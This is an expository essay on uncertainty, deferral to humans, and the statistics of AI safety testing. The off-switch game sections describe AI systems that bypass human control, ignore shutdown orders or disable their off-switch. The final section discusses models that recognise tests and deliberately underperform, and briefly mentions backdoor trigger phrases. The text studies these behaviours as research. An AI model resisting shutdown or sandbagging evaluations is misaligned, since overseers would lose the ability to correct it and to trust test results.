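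These calculations assume that the reviewer is always right. If she errs in a fraction $q$ of the cases she receives, and her time costs $t$ per case, then a review costs $c_h = t + q\,c_e$. For example, if an error again costs 20, and a doctor's time costs 1 and she errs in 4% of cases, a review costs 1.8, so the model should keep any case in which its own chance of error is below 9%.

### Confidence where there were no data

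Chow's rule needs the right value of $p$, and the model's own confidence can be a very bad substitute. Suppose a model learned from patients whose result on some blood test lay between 3 and 7, and it computes the log-odds of disease as $2(x-5)$ for a result of $x$. If it hands over whenever its confidence is below 95%, doctors will see the patients with results between about 3.5 and 6.5. For a patient with a result of 20, the log-odds are 30, which implies a chance of error of about one in ten trillion, so the model will not hand her over, even though no patient in its training data had a result above 7.

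Varshney would send every rare combination of features to a person, whatever the model's confidence. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that this works only where someone has time to review the case. When a system must respond within milliseconds, the only fallback they see is for it to shut down in a reasonable way. That requires a state in which stopping is safe, which a car in the fast lane of a motorway may not have.

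### Can a system detect unfamiliar inputs at all?

A system can send rare cases to a person only if it can recognise them. When the data has only a few features, developers can count how many training examples share a given combination of values. For images or text, they need a detector, which they often have to train only on familiar data because they don't know what unfamiliar data will look like.

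In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when an algorithm can, in principle, learn to detect unfamiliar data. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as we like to the best available detector on every mixture of familiar and unfamiliar data in a specified class. No algorithm meets this standard if the class contains all possible mixtures.

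A small example shows why. Familiar patients have test results spread evenly from 0 to 10, and half of the patients who arrive are unfamiliar. In one hospital, the unfamiliar patients' results all lie between 10 and 20. In another, they all lie between 9 and 10. These are the error rates of two detectors:

| | Unfamiliar results at 10–20 | Unfamiliar results at 9–10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flag everything above 10 | 0% | 50% |
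| Flag everything above 9 | 5% | 5% |

Flagging above 10 is best in one hospital, and flagging above 9 is best in the other. The training data are the same in both hospitals because they contain only familiar patients, so more such data will not help anyone choose between the two thresholds.

Overlap causes the problem in this example, but Fang and colleagues also prove impossibility results for familiar and unfamiliar data that never overlap. For detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but there are more than $10^{7000}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels.

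Their positive results cover narrower situations, such as images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find the earlier theory too pessimistic, given that detectors work reasonably well in practice. They relax the definition from uniform to non-uniform learnability, which allows the amount of data required to depend on the particular problem. Several of the negative results then become positive, but a developer can't tell in advance how much data her own problem needs.

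The National Academies note that a detector can flag a new kind of object only if the network has learned features that distinguish it from known kinds, which depends on how varied the training data were. A network that learned to tell cars from lorries by their height may represent a horse-drawn cart exactly as it represents a car, so the detector could not flag the cart as new.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

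Conformal prediction does not try to recognise strange inputs. It turns any model's output into a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. With a target of 90%, it works like this:

1. Set aside 99 cases with known labels that played no part in training.
2. Give each a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true label.
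3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
4. For a new case, include every label whose score would be at or below the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.7, the set contains every label the model gives a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives a patient a 55% probability of pneumonia, 35% of bronchitis and 10% of cancer, the set is "pneumonia or bronchitis". A developer can then have the system answer when the set has one label and hand the case to a person otherwise.

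The reason for the 90th score is a matter of counting. The new case has a true label and therefore a score, though nobody knows it yet. Together with the 99 old scores that makes 100, and if the new case is no different in kind from the old ones, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. It falls among the lowest 90 with a probability of 90%, leaving ties aside. In general, with $n$ calibration cases and an error target of $\alpha$, the cutoff is the $k$-th smallest score, where

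$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

The argument requires only that the old and new cases be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The argument holds even if the model is poor, but the sets then become large.

The formula needs a lot of data when the error target is very low. With 99 cases and a target of 1%, $k$ is 99, so the cutoff is the highest score in the sample. A target of 0.1% needs at least 999 cases. With fewer, the only valid set is the one that contains every label.

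*Conformal Risk Control* (2022), by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, extends the method from errors to harm. Developers choose a setting, such as how readily the system hands over, that can only lower the loss as it becomes more cautious. If no single loss can exceed $B$ and $\hat R$ is the average loss on the calibration cases, they take the least cautious setting for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha .$$

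The expected loss on a new case is then at most $\alpha$. When the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, 99 cases and a 10% target allow nine errors, which gives the 90th smallest score again. But if a missed disease has a loss of 20 and the target is an average loss of 0.1, the second term alone is 0.2 with 99 cases. No setting can qualify with fewer than 199 cases, even if the loss is zero on all of them. Meeting the same target therefore takes more calibration data for severe harms than for mild ones, although less is usually available.

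### What the 90% can hide

A system can cover 95% of cases in four fifths of its patients and 70% in the remaining fifth:

$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 90\% .$$

If the remaining fifth come from a clinic with an old scanner, their sets leave out the true answer six times as often as everyone else's, yet the overall figure is still exactly on target. Developers can calibrate the clinic separately once they know it matters and have enough cases from it. They can't do this for a group nobody has thought of, so the developers' own uncertainty remains.

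The figure also averages over cases the system keeps and cases it hands over. Suppose a system with a 10% target error rate labels 100 patients "ill" or "healthy" and makes ten errors. Fifty patients get a set with one label, and fifty get a set with both and are handed over. A set with both labels can't be wrong, so all ten errors fall among the fifty patients the system keeps, an error rate of 20%. A hospital that wants at most 10% errors among the answers it acts on has to calibrate directly on the error rate for those answers.

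A large set also does not show what kind of uncertainty produced it, since the set is "heads or tails" for both the fair coin and the trick coin.

### When the new cases differ

A new scanner breaks exchangeability, so the counting argument no longer applies. If the shift is limited, a weaker guarantee still holds. For example, if at most 5% of new patients are of a kind the calibration data lacked, overall coverage is at least 95% of 90%, or 85.5%, even if the sets are wrong for all of those patients. Using the 95th smallest score as the cutoff raises this lower bound to just over 90%.

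*Conformal Prediction under Lévy–Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025), by Aolaritei, Wang and colleagues, allows a limited share of cases to change arbitrarily and every other score to move by a limited amount. To compensate, the method sets its threshold by taking a higher-ranked score and adding that amount to it. Someone has to supply both limits, and they can't be estimated from data collected before the shift.

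The National Academies say that developers need to calibrate uncertainty to the conditions after deployment. How fast they can do this depends on how soon the true outcome is known. A self-driving car can record within seconds where a pedestrian went, so it can recalibrate as it drives, and simple corrections with one or two parameters need very little data. When a model predicts whether a tumour will return, the outcome may not be known for years, and by then the hospital may be using a different scanner.

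Language models raise another difficulty because their possible answers can't be listed to form a prediction set. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split an answer into separate claims and delete those whose confidence is below a calibrated cutoff. They report guarantees of 80% to 90% that all the remaining claims are correct, while keeping most of the original text. The guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions. An agent's steps don't meet this assumption because each depends on its earlier steps.

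Models often fail to abstain when the decision is left to them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on questions from 20 datasets. Many of the questions were unanswerable, underspecified or based on a false premise. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and extra training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. A carefully written system prompt helped somewhat. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may be out of date, but the result fits the argument that grading answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing.

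### The off-switch game

A system can be unsure about what people want as well as about facts, and some researchers hope that this would give it a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that can act at once, bypassing human control, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, a human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility, but it doesn't know how much the action would bring her.

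Let the action be worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7$, and switching off is worth 0. A perfect overseer would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring to her is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. If she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$ in either case, deferring is worth

$$0.9 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.1 \times 20\,e = 9 - 11e .$$

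| Option | Expected value |
| --- | --- |
| Act at once | 7 |
| Switch off | 0 |
| Defer, overseer never errs | 9 |
| Defer, overseer errs in 10% of cases | 7.9 |
| Defer, overseer errs in 20% of cases | 6.8 |

Deferring becomes worse than acting when $e$ exceeds $2/11$, or about 18%, but the threshold depends on the type of error. If the overseer never allows a bad action but sometimes blocks good ones, deferring becomes worse than acting when she blocks more than about 22% of the good ones. If she approves everything, deferring has a value of 7, the same as acting, so the robot has no reason to bypass her even though she prevents no bad actions.

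A robot that is certain an action is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect overseer, and it prefers to act if there is any chance she will block the action. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a version where the human signals her preferences and the robot has to estimate them. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

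For a robot whose belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the advantage of deferring over the best alternative as

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{override}),$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action of value $U$, and $\pi'$ is its slope. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her choice depends on the action's value. The second is what her interventions would cost if she pressed the switch at random. In their example, a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

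A robot made as uncertain as possible would be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excess uncertainty reduces value more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### When deferring loses its appeal

The advantage of deferring can be very small. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant that may book a hotel for Alice. It believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Asking is worth less than booking at once if the assistant mishears a yes as a no, or the reverse, in more than about 1.2% of cases.

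Neth also notes that the argument relies on the system valuing information, which it will if it maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, or that avoid unknown probabilities, sometimes prefer not to learn. Several of the cautious decision rules discussed earlier produce such agents, so making an agent cautious in this sense may weaken its reason to defer. Deference is then no longer guaranteed, but it doesn't follow that these agents would usually resist. Neth adds that nothing in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility.

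The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files, and can see whether the code is legacy or modern. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

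| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Under the best joint policy, the assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational user half the time. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, she could decide every case. But Garber and colleagues show that giving the user more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes means that the assistant defers less under the best policy.

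### Carey's objection: errors in the system itself

People want an off switch mainly in case a system's design is flawed, and Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that goal uncertainty gives little protection in that case. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) In Carey's games, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. The human knows which, and can advise the system. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error that leads the system to value the −50 outcome at +54. The system then chooses the risky action whatever the human recommends, and ignores her instruction to shut down. The error coincides with a risky action worth −50 in 5% of cases, which gives an average loss of 2.5, more than the game can earn in all other cases.

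The system in this example is uncertain about which payoff applies, but not about the faulty formula that computes the payoffs. Carey notes that a wrong prior would have the same effect. If the robot in the off-switch game assigns the bad outcome a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, it will prefer acting to deferring once the overseer errs in more than about 0.2% of cases, when the correct threshold is 18%.

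Hard-coding the system to obey a shutdown order restores a positive average of 0.9 in Carey's game, but only until the system finds a way to avoid the button. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it works properly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists the two requirements these patches violate: a system should neither block its own shutdown nor cause it. Carey would prefer a shutdown module that is small and simple enough to verify, works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong, and gives the system no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a design is feasible within the same framework but does not provide one.

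A human override can also be wrong. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Milli and colleagues consider a system's willingness to ignore an error-prone human desirable, while Carey considers it a flaw. A self-driving car should plainly ignore an override from a toddler. But when nobody has been able to check a system's beliefs, Carey's position seems safer, because the human's errors are visible and the system's may not be.

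### Yudkowsky's objection: nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection concerns a system that works as designed. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a reply from MIRI, his organisation, to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed the off-switch game. Deferring is valuable because the human's choice carries information, but a capable system could get that information in other ways, such as watching people and reading what they write. Once it has learned all it can, it learns nothing new from her choice and pursues its best estimate of what she wants. If it foresees this, it may also avoid being switched off now so that it can finish learning and act later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a version of the problem, noting that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, consult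 those sources, and then decide.

One reply is that a system which has correctly learned what people want no longer needs correcting. If it gave the true preferences a reasonable prior probability and updated well on the evidence, it will usually be right by the time it stops deferring. On this view, the objection is a form of Carey's, because the end of deference does harm only when the prior or the updating is wrong. Another reply is that complete learning is far off, and deference until then would be very valuable.

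The first reply seems correct, but it leaves the most important problem for developers unsolved. Nobody knows how to write down a prior that would reliably lead a system to people's real preferences, because people act on them so inconsistently. If the prior excludes the truth, more evidence can make the system confidently wrong, as in the example of the fair coin that both of a guardrail's theories got wrong. Goal uncertainty may therefore be useful while a system is learning, but it can't replace a switch that works regardless of what the system believes.

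### The people who receive the cases

All of these calculations should use the overseer's error rate on the cases the model hands over, not her average over ordinary cases. The model hands over the cases it finds hard, and people often find those hard too. If a doctor errs in 4% of all cases but in 25% of those handed to her, the threshold from Chow's rule rises from 9% to 30%, and the model should keep many cases it is fairly unsure about.

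People also tend to follow the machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right only 20% of the time, and the most experienced 45%. An overseer who defers this much will approve most of what a system proposes, and the off-switch game gives a robot no incentive to prevent this.

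When a model hands a case over to a person, it may help to withhold the model's guess. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) found that people judged wildlife photographs better when they were told that the model had deferred but were not shown its prediction, though this was a single task with low stakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. In most of those experiments a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the result is weaker evidence about systems that divide the cases between people and AI.

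The number of cases also matters. Suppose that ten out of 10,000 patients are of a truly new kind, and that a detector catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Doctors then receive about 500 false alarms along with the nine real ones, so fewer than one flag in 50 is genuine. At three minutes each, the reviews take about 25 hours. In a 2006 review of drug safety alerts, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of those overrides were probably sensible, but clinicians who get used to dismissing alerts will also dismiss some that matter.

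Chow's rule treats each case separately, so it doesn't account for the reviewer's workload. If every extra case makes the reviewer slightly worse at all the others, handing over another case does more harm when the reviewer already has many. A hospital whose doctors can properly examine 50 cases a day should send them the 50 in which review is expected to prevent the most harm, even if the rule selects 500.

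### Who gets the remaining errors

Abstention can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy for some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports that, on five image and text datasets, abstention tended to widen existing accuracy gaps between groups, especially when the model relied on a misleading pattern. For some groups, accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

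This happens when a model is confidently wrong about one group, as in the following example with 900 patients in group A and 100 in group B:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident predictions | 784 of 800 right | 24 of 40 right | 808 of 840 right |
| Unsure predictions | 60 of 100 right | 48 of 60 right | 108 of 160 right |
| Accuracy if it answers all | 93.8% | 72% | 91.6% |
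| Accuracy if it answers only when confident | 98% | 60% | 96.2% |

Group B may be no worse off, since the model now gives its patients 16 wrong answers instead of 28, and a good doctor may handle the other 60 patients well. But staff who know that the model is right 96% of the time when it answers will trust its answers for group B too much. Group B patients are also far more likely to wait for a review (60% compared with 11%), which matters if delay is harmful.

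Jones and colleagues got better results by first training models to have similar accuracy in every group. Abstaining then improved accuracy for each group. This training requires developers to know which groups to compare, so it can't protect a group whose members nobody has identified.

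## What does a test with no failures show?

Developers can test whether a language model refuses dangerous requests by sending it several hundred and counting the harmful answers. A clean result, in which nobody observes a harmful outcome, does not show that the harm rate is zero. A model that gives one harmful answer per 1,000 requests will pass a test of 520 requests more often than not. A clean result also covers only the harms the scorer looked for, so it can't replace a search for new kinds of hazard.

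### The rule of three

If each of $n$ independent trials causes harm with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no harm at all is $(1-p)^n$. To get an upper bound on $p$, we look for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if a test of 520 requests produces no harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harm is about 0.57%, or one in 174. If the true rate were higher, at least 95% of such tests would have produced some harm. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.57%, because that probability also depends on what we believed before the test.

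A bound of 0.57% may be good enough for a minor fault. But a model that failed at that rate would give about 5,700 harmful answers per million requests of the same kind.

In 2013, American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, an autonomous car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), estimates that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to provide this kind of evidence, even under aggressive assumptions. It concludes that road testing alone can't provide it before the cars go on sale. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), gives the RAND figure for showing a fatality rate 20% lower than that of human drivers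 as about 5 billion miles.

### How far a clean result can move belief

Kaur (2026) asks how much a test with no failures should change someone's mind. The paper, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a company laboratory. Kaur acknowledges that its mathematics is elementary, and readers can check the main figures with a calculator.

The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is some worrying value $p$ and that it is only half as high. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

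$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n}.$$

Multiplying the prior odds of the worrying hypothesis by $\Lambda_0$ gives the new odds. A ratio near 1 means that the result is hardly evidence at all. These are the values for 520 requests, for someone who starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely:

| Worrying rate | Chance of a clean result at that rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the worrying rate afterwards |
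| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.97 | 49% |

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a given testing budget. A clean result reaches this ceiling when the laboratory runs as many trials as the budget allows. If the budget allows 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cannot even halve the odds unless the worrying rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000.

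The evidence needed to justify releasing a model depends on the stakes. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. A test with no failures then justifies release only if it cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. This takes 915 requests if an unsafe model fails on 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it fails on 1 in 10,000.

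Kaur claims that, when the worrying rate is 1 in 100, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. The arithmetic is right, but that rate would produce about five failures in 520 requests, so seeing only one is also evidence for the lower rate. If the question is instead whether the model can produce a certain output at all, one reproducible failure almost settles it, which no number of clean results can do.

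### Eight evaluation suites

Kaur applied these formulas to eight evaluation suites with between 250 and 2,100 items each. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%, and seven of the eight are large enough. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a suite needs about 3,000 prompts, more than any of the eight contains. At that rate, AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, would show no failures 59% of the time, and StrongREJECT, which has 313, would show none 73% of the time.

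Comparing two models takes more data than bounding one model's harm rate. If a new version cuts the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, the suites have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the improvement. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model.

The audit assumes the harm rates and takes only the number of items from each suite, so it doesn't measure the suites' quality. The suites also measure different things. XSTest uses 250 safe prompts to check for unnecessary refusals, while SafetyBench tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

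A stricter scorer can make a test with no failures more informative by counting borderline answers as harmful, which raises the rate being measured. The added information is about borderline answers, though, and concluding from their absence that a catastrophic answer is also less likely requires a separate assumption.

### When 520 prompts are fewer than 520 trials

Benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template. If a model refuses one of them, it will probably refuse the others, so each extra prompt adds less information than an independent trial would. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If each template has $m$ prompts, and results within a template have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size is

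$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly. Either way, the correlation has to come from outside the test, because a run with no failures doesn't show whether failures would have come in clusters.

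Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 illustrates a related problem. It reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive answers, so the rate per answer matters more to them. If one bad answer was enough to flag a prompt, there could have been from four to 20 bad answers.

Failures can also cluster in time. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which the chance of a failure depends on the previous result. Suppose a system fails on 1% of demands, but after each failure has a 90% chance of failing again. Its failures come in runs that average ten. It has a 59% chance of passing 520 demands in a row, compared with 0.5% for a system with the same failure rate but independent failures.

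### Would the test have found the harm?

A test with no failures shows little if a dangerous model would also have passed it. To check this, testers need a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. If they can get the control to show the capability in only two of ten attempts, one unsuccessful attempt on a new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks it.

Testers also need to know how often the procedure triggers on an acceptable model. Let $q_1$ be the probability that it elicits harm from a dangerous model and $q_0$ the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. One clean attempt then has a likelihood ratio of

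$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

If $q_1$ is 90% and $q_0$ is 10%, the ratio is 0.11, and one attempt gives as much evidence as roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts at a worrying rate of 1 in 1,000. If $q_0$ is 85%, the ratio is 0.67 and the attempt gives much less evidence. So a high attack success rate is not enough to make a test informative. Kaur adds that an attempt here means a whole campaign, so an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the previous reply, has made one attempt.

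### From the test to actual use

A model can be safe in English and harmful in a language that the test doesn't include. If half of its users write in that language, developers can't infer any limit on the harm it does from a million English prompts without a failure. To say anything about those users, developers need a linking assumption, which states how the test prompts relate to the prompts in use.

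One such assumption is that no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the test. The harm rate in use can then be at most ten times the rate in the test, so a bound of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. Prompts in the other language break this assumption because they never appear in the test.

Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the real requests. This is unsurprising, since most users aren't attacking the model. A comparison with real attacks would be more important, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

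### Extrapolating from near misses

A test can come back clean even though some requests came close to producing harm. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast what will happen with many more requests:

1. Collect a sample of requests, for example 1,000.
2. For each one, estimate the probability $p$ of a harmful answer, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability the model gives to a particular harmful text.
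3. Take the ten highest probabilities and convert each to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$.
4. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to a rarer request, such as the worst in 100,000.

For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has a harm probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has one of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in requests, the worst request in 10,000 will have a harm probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

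Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest harm probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, but 72% were within a factor of ten. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

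Those figures are for the probability of one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5.

The method yields more information than the rule of three from a test with no failures, but only if the rarest requests follow the same pattern as the merely rare ones. A secret phrase that turned a model from harmless to harmful would not fit that pattern. Jones and colleagues also didn't study distribution shift, and their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many requests as the sample.

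### Estimating rare outputs from the inside

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often a given token would be a small language model's top choice on random text. The models had one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion samples to find the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 samples.

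One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution where the rare output is more common, then corrects for the alteration. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered distribution as under the original counts for a thousandth as much.

The other approach uses the model's internal activations and doesn't have to find an input that produces the rare output token. The main version records the activations just before the final step for 65,536 samples and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion artificial samples, and counts how many would produce the token.

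Importance sampling did best, followed by the activation method and then ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton scored the estimates after applying a correction fitted using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. When Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without this correction in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no input that produced them. The activation method gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens, because it treats uncorrelated parts of the activations as independent, which they may not be.

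Parulekar and Liu propose splitting a rare event into a chain of more common ones, just as a one-in-a-million chance can be estimated as six successive steps of one in ten. Their estimates were less biased but varied more. When the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, the older activation method often did better because it tended to overestimate.

Wu and Hilton still see more promise in using activations. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. A follow-up from the Alignment Research Center, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), presents a method that beats sampling without running any inputs, though only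 for untrained networks with random weights.

A single token is very different from a harmful plan, and developers could block it. To estimate the risk from whole answers, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's activations to make it less safe, samples 1,000 answers to each request, and corrects for the alteration. The estimates generally agreed with brute-force sampling. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that this method can underestimate the risk. If half of the harm comes from a kind of answer that the altered model almost never gives, the estimate will usually be about half the true value, even if testers see many harmful answers.

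### Starting from a partial belief

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Conservative Bayesian inference uses this knowledge without requiring a complete prior distribution. Zhao and colleagues apply it to self-driving cars. The assessor first states a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the fatality rate is at least 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The assessor then considers every prior distribution consistent with this belief and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the test. This is a practical use of the sets of probabilities that some philosophers defend.

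Let $\theta$ be the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and let $b$ be the higher rate she wants to rule out. After $n$ miles without a fatality, the worst prior puts probability $\theta$ on $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $b$, so her confidence that the rate is at most $b$ is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

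This method requires 69 million failure-free miles to show with 95% confidence that a car is as safe as human drivers if $\theta$ is 90%, and 476 million if $\theta$ is 10%. The classical figure is 275 million. But no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that the failure rate is below $\varepsilon$, because the assessor's stated belief provides no basis for a lower rate.

The theorem guarantees the calculation, but the result depends on the 90% figure, and no experiment has measured how often such claims turn out to be wrong. For a car, the figure might come from a simple emergency system that engineers can verify separately, and from the record of similar systems. It is hard to see what would justify 90% for a large language model.

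Conservative Bayesian inference can also include an assumption that links a system's safety in one setting to its safety in another. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, and the assessor is 99% sure that it will be no less safe in a second city. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the car needs another 19 million clean miles in the second city. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than it needed in the first city, because her strong initial belief applied only there.

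Calculations that look cautious can still mislead. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that records which count failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them conservatively. Salako and Zhao's theorem implies that if an assessor suspects that results are strongly correlated, a very long run without failures can eventually lower the guaranteed confidence. If all the results are bound to be the same, a million successes are no more surprising than one, so the longer the run, the more it supports the hypothesis that the test was uninformative.

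### If the model recognises the test

A model that behaves well only when it detects a test produces this kind of correlation. Kaur cites work by van der Weij and colleagues showing that language models can deliberately underperform on evaluations.

How much evidence a test with no failures provides depends on how the model detects the test. If it recognises 90% of the prompts as tests, each independently of the others, then 520 prompts count as only about 52, and the upper bound on its harm rate in use rises to almost 6%. If it instead has a 50% chance of recognising the whole test and behaving well throughout, a dangerous model will pass at least half the time, however many prompts there are. A clean result can at most halve the odds that the model is dangerous, so someone who initially put the probability of danger at 50% should still put it at 33% or higher.

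A positive control doesn't solve this unless it is as good at recognising tests as the model being tested. Otherwise the testers will detect the control's failures, miss those of the model being tested, and overestimate how much their clean result shows.

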